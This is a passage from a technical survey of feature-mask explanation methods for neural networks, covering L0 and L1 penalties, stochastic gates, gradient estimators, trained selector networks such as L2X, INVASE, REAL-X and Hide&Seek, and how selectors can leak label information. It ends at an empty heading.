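Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, apply the budget form to relaxed masks, whose entries may add up to at most k. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. Compute the slope of the discrepancy for each entry, and form a binary mask v that keeps up to k features, choosing those whose entries would lower the discrepancy fastest if raised.
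2. Move the current mask part of the way towards v.

Since both masks are within the budget, so is any mixture of them.

In the four-feature example with k = 2, suppose the search starts with every mask entry at 0.5. The slopes favour features 1 and 2, so v is (1, 1, 0, 0). With the paper's basic step sizes, the mask moves towards {1,2}, reaching about (0.94, 0.94, 0.06, 0.06) after two steps. Its entries then sum to 2, but all four are still non-zero.

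A budget on the sum of the mask values can also change which features are selected. With k = 1, the best relaxed mask is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which has a discrepancy of about 0.53. The best binary mask with one feature is {3}, which has a discrepancy of 0.81. The relaxed mask has a lower discrepancy because it can split a budget of one feature between two.

Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on colour photographs with 150,528 input values each. They fixed the highest-ranked values, randomised the rest and measured the discrepancy as they fixed more values. On the digits, a mask optimised for one budget did well at that size and less well at others. Averaging the masks from several budgets gave a better overall ranking. On the photographs, the averaged ranking beat the original penalised method at every size, but the penalised method had only one mask per image,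 so averaging may account for part of the gain.

### L1 with a free allowance

Some later methods keep L1 and adjust it. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, split a time series into L frequency bands and learn a mask over the bands. Their size penalty is

max(Σm / L − r, 0)

In this method, the mask controls how much of the signal passes, which suits a sum better than a count. The user sets how sparse the explanation should be through the allowance r, usually between 0.05 and 0.15. Once the average mask entry is below r, the penalty no longer shrinks the kept bands. The method also fixes λ at 1 to limit tuning.

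The allowance can hide how many bands a prediction depends on. The experiment on recordings of spoken digits used 128 bands and r = 0.10. A mask with every entry at 0.1 would incur no penalty, but because the method replaces removed bands with zero, this mask would pass the whole recording at a tenth of its amplitude. A classifier that ignores loudness would then give the same answer as for the original recording. The learned masks were more selective, with an average entropy equal to that of about 430 equally weighted frequencies out of 4,001.

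When the classifier received only the 10% of frequencies that FLEXtime ranked highest, it gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the best competing method. Across six tasks on real recordings, FLEXtime was best or statistically tied for best on this measure.

### What a count leaves out

The L0 penalty counts every kept feature equally, whatever it means to a reader. A pixel of sky adds as much to the penalty as a pixel of a tumour, and "the" adds as much as "not". If some features are more expensive to obtain or harder to understand, the objective needs a separate weight for each feature.

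The count also depends on the choice of features, as with pixels and wavelets. If a language model splits a word into three tokens, keeping that word adds three to the count when the features are tokens and one when they are words.

Brüsch and colleagues compared their mask over frequency bands with a mask over individual frequencies, using the same form of L1 penalty. On the spoken digits, the single-frequency masks scored 0.56 and the band masks scored 0.91 on the same test. On heart recordings, the two scores were close, at 0.89 and 0.87. The versions also differed in their replacement values and smoothness terms, so grouping frequencies into bands may not explain the whole gap on the digits.

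When all the members of a group share one gate, the penalty can count either features or groups. Louizos and colleagues count features, so opening the gate for a group of 256 pixels adds a penalty of 256λ. If each open group added only λ, a large region would receive the same penalty as a small one, and the search would favour large regions wherever they matched the prediction better.

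## Finding the mask by gradient descent with random gates

The L0 penalty has no slope for gradient descent to follow, because each non-zero mask entry adds λ however small the entry is. Restricting the entries to 0 and 1 doesn't help, because gradient descent can't move an entry from 1 to 0 in small steps.

Louizos and colleagues avoid this by making the mask random. Each entry becomes a gate z_j, which is 1 with probability π_j and 0 otherwise, independently of the other gates. The search adjusts the probabilities, which can change smoothly. Louizos and colleagues designed the method to remove weights from neural networks, but it works the same way for masks over input features.

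### Why the ideal mask is still the answer

The new objective is the average of the old one over random masks:

J(π) = E[D(z)] + λ·(π1 + … + πn)

The sum of the probabilities is the average number of features kept. To see how J depends on one gate, hold the others fixed and split the average according to whether gate j is on:

J = π_j·(E[D | z_j = 1] + λ) + (1 − π_j)·E[D | z_j = 0] + λ·(sum of the other probabilities)

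This is a straight line in π_j, with slope

E[D | z_j = 1] − E[D | z_j = 0] + λ

A gate should therefore open if keeping its feature lowers the average discrepancy by more than λ. A straight line between 0 and 1 is either flat or lowest at one of its ends, so we can start from any probabilities and move each in turn to 0 or 1 without raising J. This means no random mask can have a lower J than the best binary mask.

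The theorem about ideal masks also holds for J, with the same condition on λ. Under that condition, J also has no minimisers with intermediate probabilities. J is an average over the masks that can be drawn, so at its minimum all of them must be ideal. If one gate had a probability between 0 and 1, two of those masks would differ only in that feature and so have different sizes, which is impossible because all ideal masks have the same size.

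This argument applies to the penalised form but not to a budget on the average number of features. In the four-feature example, f(z) = 0.9·z1·z2 + 0.05·z3, the best binary mask with one feature is {3}, with a discrepancy of 0.81. Opening gates 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each also keeps one feature on average but lowers the average discrepancy to 0.68. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) proves that random gates and fixed subsets give the same answer under a budget of k features, but only if some k features contain all the available information about the target and each adds something that all the others lack. The example's budget of one feature breaks this assumption.

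The clipped discrepancy, max(D − ε, 0), has to be computed for each mask before averaging. Clipping the average instead would let very good masks compensate for insufficient ones.

With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks, so we have to estimate J from random draws. But each drawn gate is exactly 0 or 1, and a tiny change in π_j usually leaves it unchanged, so differentiating through the draw gives no useful gradient. We can smooth the gates, or estimate the gradient of J from the discrepancies alone.

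### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues smooth the gates with what they call the hard concrete distribution. Each gate has one learned number, log α, and three fixed settings: a temperature β between 0 and 1, and two limits, γ below 0 and ζ above 1. One draw takes three steps:

1. Sample u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The result lies strictly between 0 and 1.
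2. Stretch it to the wider range from γ to ζ: s̄ = s·(ζ − γ) + γ.
3. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Suppose β = 0.5, γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and log α = 0. A draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.059 and s̄ = −0.029, which clips to a gate of exactly 0. A draw of u = 0.6 gives s = 0.692 and a gate of 0.73, and u = 0.8 gives a gate of exactly 1. Because the 0.73 gate depends smoothly on log α, gradient descent can calculate how a slightly larger log α would have changed the gate, and hence the prediction.

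The average count also has an exact formula. The gate is non-zero when s is greater than −γ/(ζ − γ), which is 1/12 here. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the noise, L = log u − log(1 − u):

L > β·log(−γ/ζ) − log α

This noise follows the logistic distribution, for which the chance of exceeding t is sigmoid(−t). Therefore

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β·log(−γ/ζ))

With these settings, each probability equals sigmoid(log α + 1.20). The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities, and we can compute its gradient without sampling.

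After the search, a test-time rule removes the noise:

ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)·(ζ − γ) + γ))

The table shows how a gate behaves at three values of log α.

| log α | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a fraction | Chance of exactly 1 | Chance of non-zero | Test-time value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1 |

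The test-time value is a fraction when log α is between about −2.4 and 2.4, so we have to round it to get a binary mask. Rounding at 0.5 keeps the features whose log α is positive.

De Cao and colleagues use a variant that stretches the range only at the lower end, from −0.2 to 1, so a gate can be exactly 0 but never exactly 1. They reason that only an exact 0 is certain to hide a word. For the same reason, they score each word by the probability that its gate is non-zero rather than by the gate's test-time value.

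The method loses its guarantee when gates can be fractional. The straight-line argument holds only if every draw is 0 or 1, and at log α = 0 more than half the draws are neither. In the earlier model h(z) = 4·z1·(1 − z1) + z2·z3, feature 1 has no effect in any binary mask. But if gates 2 and 3 are closed, a hard concrete gate on feature 1 with log α = 0 lowers the average discrepancy from 1 to about 0.61, because the model responds to the fractions. At λ = 0.1 the gate adds a penalty of 0.077, so the total loss still falls, even though the gate does nothing once rounded. A lower β makes fractions rarer, but it also makes the slopes steeper and less frequent, so the search becomes noisier.

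### Gaussian gates

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* uses a simpler gate, which adds Gaussian noise to a learned number μ and clips the result:

z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise)), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

The chance of a non-zero gate is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At test time, the gate is μ itself, clipped to between 0 and 1. The paper starts every gate at μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, which gives a 16% chance of exactly 0, a 16% chance of exactly 1 and a 68% chance of a fraction. This σ makes the penalty's slope as steep as possible at the start, so that the gates on irrelevant features begin to close quickly.

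The noise also allows closed gates to reopen. A gate clipped to 0 receives no gradient, so without noise it would stay closed permanently. Noise makes some draws positive, and the gate can reopen if those draws improve the match. In one of the paper's linear-regression runs, a relevant feature's gate reopened after 4,000 passes through the data, while the same gate in a noise-free version never did.

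Logistic noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does, and the paper argues that this makes hard concrete gates unstable. The paper tests this by training networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with the penalty set to keep about six pixels and each run repeated from 20 random starts. The number of pixels kept had a variance of 3.8 with hard concrete gates and 1 with Gaussian gates, and the Gaussian gates chose more consistent pixels. Accuracy was similar, at 91.7% and 92.4%. Because the networks were trained along with their gates, some of the variation may come from the networks, which would not happen with a fixed black box.

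Louizos and colleagues, by contrast, criticize clipped Gaussian noise because its underlying distribution has a single peak, so it imitates an on-off switch less well than the hard concrete distribution, which can have a peak near each end. Researchers still use Gaussian gates to select features across a whole dataset. For example, *GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) uses one set of gates for all patients in a model that predicts survival times.

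### Straight-through gradients

In *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, Jia and Rinard (2023) avoid random gates. Each feature has a hidden real number, and its mask entry is 1 if that number is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so the model always runs on a binary mask. To compute gradients, the method uses the "straight-through" estimator, which ignores the rounding step and applies the slope for the mask entry directly to the hidden number. This estimator has no sampling noise, but the slope it uses is not a true slope, because the rounded mask doesn't change smoothly.

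In the four-feature example with λ = 0.1, the slope of the discrepancy for feature 1 at the mask {1,2} is only −0.09, because the prediction is already nearly right. The penalty's slope of +0.1 outweighs this, so the hidden number for feature 1 keeps falling, even though dropping the feature would raise the discrepancy by 0.90. If the hidden number crosses zero while feature 2 is still in the mask, the discrepancy's slope jumps to −1.71 and feature 1 soon returns.

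Jia and Rinard report that their masks can change after every iteration, so the result depends on when training stops. They therefore take a moving average of the masks, giving each new mask a weight of 0.1, and keep the features whose average is at least 0.5.

Identical starting values can cause a worse failure. Jia and Rinard give all the hidden numbers the same positive starting value, so the first mask keeps everything. For a fixed black box with squared error, this mask matches the prediction perfectly, and the slope of the discrepancy is zero for every feature. The penalty then lowers all the hidden numbers at the same rate until they cross zero together. In the four-feature example, the mask can then never restore features 1 and 2, because each has zero slope without the other. Jia and Rinard train the network along with the mask on changing batches of data, which should keep the hidden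 numbers from staying equal. Someone explaining a single prediction would have to start the hidden numbers at different values.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) uses straight-through gradients to learn pixel masks that explain an image classifier. It adds a penalty of |m − m²| for each mask entry's value m before rounding. The penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, which pushes entries toward 0 or 1 so that rounding changes them less.

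### Using only the model's outputs

All of these methods need the slope of f, so they don't work for a model that only returns outputs. REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning, needs only the discrepancy of each sampled mask. Write π_j = sigmoid(a_j), so that a_j can take any value. The slope of the average discrepancy with respect to a_j is then

E[(D(z) − b)·(z_j − π_j)]

where b is any constant. If masks with gate j on tend to have a lower discrepancy than masks with it off, the average is negative and gradient descent opens the gate. The gates are truly binary, so the estimate is correct on average for J itself, and the guarantee about ideal masks is not lost. The penalty's slope is λ·π_j·(1 − π_j), which needs no model runs.

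The drawback is that these estimates are noisy. In the four-feature example with every gate at 0.5 and b = 0, the true slope for gate 1 is −0.107, but single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.356. A quarter of the time, a draw keeps feature 1 but not feature 2, and the estimate pushes gate 1 strongly in the wrong direction. Reducing the standard error to a third of the true slope takes about 100 model runs. Setting b to the average discrepancy, 0.64, reduces this to about 18 runs, because a mask then pushes down the gates of the features it keeps only if it does worse than average. In practice, a running average of recent discrepancies can serve as b.

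Other estimators reduce the noise by comparing pairs of masks. *ARM* (2018) draws one uniform number u_j for each gate. The first mask keeps feature j if u_j is above 1 − π_j, and the second keeps it if u_j is below π_j. The estimated slope for gate j is the first mask's discrepancy minus the second's, times (u_j − ½). On the paper's single-gate test problem, these estimates varied clearly less than REINFORCE's. *L0-ARM* (2019) uses this estimator with the L0 penalty, which requires one extra run of the model per step.

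A descendant of this method has recently worked for pixel masks. *Active Data Acquisition with Side Information via Discrete Diffusion Priors* (2026) trains a network to choose which pixels of an image to observe, and scores its choices with a frozen image model. The training compares the losses of paired masks, so no gradient passes through the image model. The aim is to reconstruct the image rather than explain a prediction, but the method uses the model in the same way as a black box that can only be queried.

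### The procedure for one input

With hard concrete gates and access to the gradients of f, the search for a single input can run as follows:

1. Choose the replacement values r, the discrepancy D, the tolerance ε and a final penalty weight λ. Compute and store f(x).
2. Set log α to 2 for every feature, which gives each gate a 96% chance of being non-zero. Start with a penalty weight close to zero.
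3. Draw a gate for every feature, and form the masked input z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ r. Repeat this for a few independent draws.
4. Run the model on each masked input and average the discrepancies. Add the current penalty weight times the sum of the probabilities that the gates are non-zero.
5. Compute the slope of this total with respect to every log α, and take a step downhill.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, raising the penalty weight gradually to λ, until the probabilities settle.
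7. Apply the test-time rule and round at 0.5 to get a binary mask.
8. Run the model on the binary mask. If its discrepancy is above ε, lower λ and search again. If it is within ε, try dropping each kept feature in turn.
9. Repeat from a few different random seeds, and return the smallest sufficient mask.

A run with 500 steps and four draws per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model, whatever the number of features. Louizos and colleagues used one draw per step when training networks, which is faster but noisier. If the model's gradients are unavailable, binary gates replace the draws in step 3, and REINFORCE or a paired estimator is used to estimate the slope in step 5.

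The replacement values in step 1 have to stay fixed, or the search can learn values that make the empty mask sufficient. This happened when De Cao and colleagues masked a network's internal states and learned the replacement vector along with the mask for a single example. The search masked every state at every layer.

Step 8 matters because the search only ever measures average discrepancies over noisy masks. The final binary mask may never have appeared among them.

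### Local minima

With binary gates, the search can stop at a local minimum of J that is not the global minimum. At a binary mask, the slope for each gate gives the exact change in the objective from switching that one feature. A mask is therefore a local minimum of J whenever every single-feature switch would make the objective worse.

In the four-feature example at λ = 0.1, there are two such masks: {1,2}, with an objective value of 0.2025, and the empty mask, with a value of 0.9025. Which of them gradient descent reaches depends on the starting probabilities. With gate 3 at 0.5, the objective is

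J = 0.856 − 0.855·π1·π2 + 0.1·(π1 + π2 + π3 + π4)

and the slope for gate 1 is 0.1 − 0.855·π2. The slope for gate 2 is the same with π1 in place of π2.

- If gates 1 and 2 both start at 0.5, each slope is −0.33. Both gates grow, which makes the slopes steeper still, and the search reaches {1,2}.
- If both start at 0.1, each slope is about +0.015. Both gates shrink, which makes each feature even less useful to the other. Gates 3 and 4 close too, and the search ends at the empty mask.

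If a gate is open 10% of the time, opening its partner can help the prediction in only one draw out of ten, and at λ = 0.1 that isn't enough to outweigh the penalty for opening the partner.

Raising λ gradually helps because this break-even point rises with λ. The probabilities of gates 1 and 2 grow if they start above λ/0.855, which is 0.117 at λ = 0.1 but only about 0.001 at λ = 0.001. If the search starts at λ = 0.001, these probabilities grow from 0.1 towards 1, and the gates stay open when λ rises to 0.1. Gate 3 also opens at first, but closes once λ passes 0.0025, the limit found earlier.

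The penalty increase shouldn't come too late, however. The gradient with respect to a_j contains the factor π_j·(1 − π_j), so a gate whose π_j has already reached 0.999 changes very slowly under a higher penalty.

Starting with the gates mostly open has a similar effect. De Cao and colleagues call this fundamental for good convergence when training a network to produce the masks. In *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction*, Cenacchi (2026) tested different penalty schedules for hard concrete gates on the internal features of text, graph and tabular models. Without a gradual schedule, results depended more on the random seed and the predicted probabilities were less reliable. Cenacchi attributes this to gates closing before the rest of the model had stabilised. A fixed black box is stable from the start, so it should gain only part of the benefit of a gradual schedule.

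No schedule for λ removes every bad local minimum. In the film review "superb cast, not bad at all", the made-up classifier needs either "superb" or both "not" and "bad". If D only measures whether the label changes, the mask that keeps "not" and "bad" is a local minimum for every λ between 0 and 1. Dropping either word raises the discrepancy by 1 and lowers the size penalty by only λ, while adding "superb" raises the penalty by λ without reducing the discrepancy. With this discrepancy, every sufficient mask that becomes insufficient when any one feature is dropped is a local minimum for those values of λ, even if it is much larger than the ideal mask.

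Ties can also stall the search. Suppose the model is z1 OR z2, λ is 0.1 and both gates start at the same value. If the search follows the exact gradient, both gates settle at 0.9, where J is 0.19, although keeping only one feature would give 0.1. The point where they settle is a saddle point rather than a local minimum, so noise in the random draws eventually moves the search towards {1} or {2}, depending on the seed.

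### How close the search gets to the exact answer

De Cao and colleagues compared the masks found by gradient descent with the optimal masks. They trained a small recurrent network to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and found the smallest sufficient sets of words by exact search. A sentence of 25 words has about 34 million possible masks, so they left out longer sentences, which made up 46% of the data. They then optimised a separate set of gates for each sentence, once with hard concrete gates and once with REINFORCE, using a moving average of the loss as the baseline b.

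| Measure | Hard concrete | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the search reached the optimum | 33% | 9% |
| Precision (share of kept words that are in the exact solution) | 81 | 75 |
| Recall (share of the exact solution's words that were kept) | 86 | 81 |
| F1, which combines the two | 81 | 74 |

Hard concrete gates did better than REINFORCE on every measure, while the two methods kept similar numbers of words. (The paper's text gives the F1 score for REINFORCE as 75, but its table gives 73.57.) The smoothing loses the theoretical guarantee, but its less noisy gradients outweighed that loss in this test.

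Even so, the better method missed the optimum for two out of three sentences, on short inputs and a small model. Its masks usually overlapped heavily with the exact solution, so they may still be useful as explanations, but calling such a mask "the smallest set of words that is enough" would be wrong for most sentences. The overlap scores are harder to interpret when a sentence has more than one optimal mask, since two such masks may have no words in common.

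REINFORCE has mostly done worse in comparisons on related problems. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for a few of a language model's 1,300 hidden units that they could change to reverse its choice between a singular and a plural verb. On average over 25 runs, hard concrete gates reversed 92.3% of the choices, used 4.3 units and took half an hour. With the same sparsity setting, REINFORCE reversed 87.6%, used 6.0 units and took 3.6 hours. With a looser setting, it reversed every choice but used 20 units.

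The problem seems to be the noise rather than the use of outputs alone. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) reports that REINFORCE with simple corrections worked poorly for learning masks over its inputs, while REBAR, a more elaborate estimator that is also correct on average, worked well. A smoothed gate without the stretching and clipping did almost as well as REBAR and is considerably simpler, so the paper uses it. None of these comparisons included the paired estimators, so they don't show how far those estimators would close the gap for a model that can only be queried.

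Recent work on masks over a model's internal parts addresses a different problem, the amount of tuning. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) drop both the penalty and the random gates. Each part has a learned score, and at every training step the method picks a random budget k and turns the scores into fractional mask values that add up to k. A single run ranks all the parts and so covers every mask size. On a benchmark for finding which parts of a language model are responsible for particular tasks, the method did significantly better than every alternative tested, including hard concrete gates with an L0 penalty. Training those gates separately for each level of sparsity took about 50 times as much compute.

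That result doesn't transfer directly to ideal masks for single predictions, because the benchmark averages over many inputs and scores how good a ranking is across all mask sizes. A ranking also produces nested masks, in which each larger mask contains every smaller one. In the four-feature example, the best one-feature mask is {3} and the best two-feature mask is {1,2}, so no ranking can produce both.

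## Training one network to produce masks for every input

A gradient search over gates must be run again for each prediction. Training a selector once replaces these searches. The selector is a neural network that takes an input and returns a mask for it, so explaining a new prediction takes only one pass through the network.

### The loss, and what a selector trades for speed

Let m(x) be the mask that the selector returns for input x. Training adjusts the selector's parameters to minimise the penalised form, summed over a dataset:

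Σ [D(m(xᵢ)) + λ·|m(xᵢ)|]

The selector's last layer usually outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. That number is either a relaxed mask entry or the probability that a gate is open, so the gradient methods for a single input also work here.

If searching for one input's mask takes 2,000 passes through the model, explaining a million predictions takes two billion passes. Training a selector on 10,000 inputs for 500 rounds takes five million passes, the same number as 2,500 separate searches. A selector is worth training if there are more than a few thousand predictions to explain.

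A network shared across all inputs may not produce the best mask for each one. In the film review "superb cast, not bad at all", the ideal mask keeps only "superb". Suppose many positive reviews in the training data contain "not bad" and few contain "superb". A selector can do well by keeping "not" and "bad" whenever both appear, so here it keeps two words instead of one. Trying to drop each kept word afterwards wouldn't shorten the mask, since it is subset-minimal and needs both words.

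All inputs also share one λ. The theorem about ideal masks sets an upper limit on λ for each input, so a value that suits most inputs can be too high for others and make their masks insufficient.

### Selectors for a frozen black box

Some selectors are trained without changing the black box. Gradients pass through it, but they update only the selector's parameters. De Cao and colleagues trained a network this way to choose words for BERT.

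Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained such a selector for a model that identifies the organism a DNA fragment comes from. The model reads each fragment as tokens of six bases. Nobody can multiply a token by 0.25, so the mask instead scales the vector that represents the token inside the model. The loss has four terms:

- the classification error on the masked fragment
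- a penalty if the model can still classify the fragment from the complementary mask
- a penalty on the mask's area
- a penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens

The first term uses the true class, so it rewards a correct prediction rather than an unchanged one.

With relaxed masks, the model did almost as well as on whole fragments. Its balanced accuracy was 98.39% instead of 99.05% for four broad groups of organisms, and 69.88% instead of 71.67% for 1,878 genera. When the researchers rounded the masks to 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 76.42% and 40.86%, even though the rounded masks kept most of the input, since about 67% of the entries were above 0.5. Many of the low entries in the relaxed masks were still above zero. Multiplying a token's vector by a small positive number shortens it but doesn't change its direction, so the model could use tokens that looked nearly blank.

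Zheng and colleagues train their time-series selector on binary masks instead. It outputs a probability π for each point in the series, draws a 0 or 1, and uses straight-through gradients. The size penalty compares π with a preset probability r:

π·log(π/r) + (1 − π)·log((1 − π)/(1 − r))

At r = 0.5, the default for explanations, this penalty is about 0.37 for both π = 0.1 and π = 0.9, so it discourages probabilities near 0 or 1 without favouring small masks. At r = 0.1, the setting for finding changes that would flip the prediction, the penalty is 0 for π = 0.1 and 1.76 for π = 0.9.

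### Selectors trained with a new predictor

A frozen model may respond oddly to masked inputs, and a model that can only be queried through an interface gives no gradients. Training the selector together with a new predictor that learns to work from masked inputs avoids both problems.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with a method called L2X. It looks for the k features whose values most reduce uncertainty about the black box's output, as measured by mutual information. Computing the mutual information exactly requires the probability of each output given any subset of features, which is usually unknown. L2X therefore trains a new network to predict the black box's output from the kept values, with the other features set to zero. The average log-probability this network assigns to the black box's output can't exceed that of the true conditional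 distribution, so raising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

During training, L2X makes k independent draws from a relaxed distribution over single features and sets each feature's mask value to the largest value it received across the draws. Two draws can select the same feature, so a training mask may contain fewer than k features. After training, the method ranks the features by the selector's scores and keeps the top k. The user chooses k, and it is the same for every input, even if some inputs need more features than others.

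Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. INVASE gives each feature its own binary gate and applies an L0 penalty. Its selector learns by an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which the selector is the actor and the predictor is the critic. A third network predicts from the full input. For each sampled mask, the selector's reward is

log-probability of the label from the masked input − log-probability from the full input − λ·(features kept)

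The middle term doesn't depend on the mask, so it doesn't change which masks are best. It makes the gradient estimates less noisy, as the constant b does in REINFORCE.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, point out that these methods explain the data when trained on recorded labels and explain a model when trained on that model's outputs. Even in the second case, the masks suit the new predictor, which only imitates the original model.

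### How the choice of features can reveal the answer

Joint training also allows leakage. Ellinson and colleagues illustrate this with a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. Temperature is a switch feature because it matters only whether it is above or below 20 °C.

A smaller case shows how far leakage can go. Let a and b each be −1 or 1, equally often and independently. A third feature, s, is negative half the time. The label equals a if s is negative and b otherwise, and a blank is 0. Each of these pairs predicts every label correctly:

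| What the selector does | What the predictor learns | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps s, and whichever of a and b sets the label | The true rule | 2 |
| Does the same, but blanks s when it isn't negative | A blank s means "use b" | 1.5 |
| Always blanks s and keeps only a or only b | The kept value is the label | 1 |
| Keeps a if the label is 1, and nothing otherwise | Anything kept means 1 | 0.5 |

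The penalty favours the last row, in which the selector computes the label and the mask merely encodes it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution keeps at most one feature. They also prove that joint training favours leaving out a switch that only determines which other features matter, as in the third row.

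L2X showed the problem on handwritten digits, where it reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. A separate evaluator, EVAL-X, tested whether the pixel values justified this accuracy. It learned from masks that kept each pixel at random with probability one half. Because these masks are unrelated to the digit, EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. Given the single pixels L2X chose, EVAL-X classified 11.4% of the images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten digits. In the same test, INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

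Ellinson and colleagues prove a more general result for switch features. Suppose a feature's values fall into separate ranges, and only the range affects the label. Then some selector and predictor can blank the feature throughout its most common range and have a lower loss than the honest pair. Leakage can therefore hide the feature on at least the fraction of inputs in that range. For s this is 50%, as in the second row, and if s were negative 80% of the time it would be 80%. This is a lower bound on the worst case, which for s is 100%, and it doesn't predict which solution a particular training run will reach.

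### Two remedies: REAL-X and Hide&Seek

REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor only on random masks, as EVAL-X does. The selector learns to choose masks from which this predictor predicts well, with an L0 penalty. The predictor can train before the selector or alongside it, with similar results, because it never learns from the selector's masks. On the digits, REAL-X had an accuracy of 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. A control method with the same optimiser but joint training scored 92.8% and 56.9%, so most of the improvement came from separating the two networks. In another test, two radiologists ranked the masks of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

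The drawback is that the predictor has to work with every possible subset of the input features. On an image of 784 pixels, random masks keep about 392 pixels, and nearly always between 350 and 434. A mask that keeps only ten is therefore unlike the masks used to train the predictor.

Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but removes the recognisable blank. It uses relaxed masks and mixes each feature with a value drawn at random from that feature's values in the training data. If s is replaced entirely, the predictor sees an ordinary-looking value of s. The size penalty is L1, and its weight rises during training as

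λₜ = (t/T)²·λ_max

where t is the current round and T the last. The quadratic rise mattered. On the six tasks described below, the average F1 score was 97 with it, 83 with a linear rise and 44 with a square-root rise, which applies the penalty much earlier.

Binary masks can leak information about the label even when replacements are drawn from their distribution given the kept features. Ellinson and colleagues state that this would be theoretically impossible, but their argument treats the kept set as fixed, when the selector actually chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose one feature is a coin toss unrelated to a yes-or-no label. The selector can keep the toss if it matches the label (heads for yes, tails for no) and otherwise drop it, so that a fresh toss replaces it. The toss that the predictor sees then matches the label 75% of the time. This trick helps only if keeping the features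 that determine the label adds a large penalty, which may be why nothing like it appeared in the experiments.

### Results when the right features are known

Ellinson and colleagues tested these methods on six synthetic tasks that earlier papers had also used. Each input has 11 independent Gaussian features, X₁ to X₁₁, and the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + e^U). The formulas for U are:

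- Task 1: X₁X₂
- Task 2: X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4
- Task 3: −10·sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4
- Task 4: task 1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise task 2
- Task 5: task 1 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise task 3
- Task 6: task 2 if X₁₁ is negative, otherwise task 3

Each cell for a task gives the percentage of relevant features the method found, then the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant. The figures are medians over 20 runs with 10,000 training examples.

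| | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| Task 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
| Task 3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| Task 4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| Task 5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| Task 6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |
| Inputs where it found the switch, tasks 4–6 | 100% | about 51% | 100% | about 58% |
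| Typical run time | 5 s | 1 h 19 min | 1 min 16 s | 3 s |

INVASE is the clearest case of leakage. In tasks 4 to 6, it found nearly all the other relevant features but missed the switch about half the time, close to the 50% in the lower bound. Correcting only the switch would raise its discovery rates in these tasks to at least 99.8%. L2X's results are harder to interpret because it had to pick five of the 11 features, so picking at random would have found the switch 45% of the time. L2X may also have needed more data, since with a million examples it found between 83% and 91% of the relevant features in these tasks.

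Jethani and colleagues had earlier run the three switch tasks. REAL-X selected the switch every time, INVASE between 38% and 47% of the time, and their jointly trained control between 25% and 35%.

Both methods ran on the same hardware, but Hide&Seek had about 3,000 parameters and trained for 500 rounds, while INVASE had about 100,000 parameters and trained for 10,000 rounds. The difference in their run times therefore isn't only due to the methods.

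Correlated features made the tasks much harder. Ellinson and colleagues took records of 30,000 credit-card customers, whose bills in consecutive months are highly correlated, and generated labels with the same six formulas, using age as the switch. On the switch tasks, Hide&Seek had F1 scores of 71 to 81, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE and 52 to 66 for REAL-X. But between 28% and 39% of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. On task 2, INVASE scored 100 and Hide&Seek scored 67. Hide&Seek and INVASE predicted actual defaults about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.770 and 0.771.

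Irrelevant features also lower Hide&Seek's F1 scores. With 89 of them added to the synthetic data, it scored between 66 and 77 on the switch tasks, and INVASE did better on task 6, with 84. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models raised its scores to between 73 and 79.

### Detecting leakage

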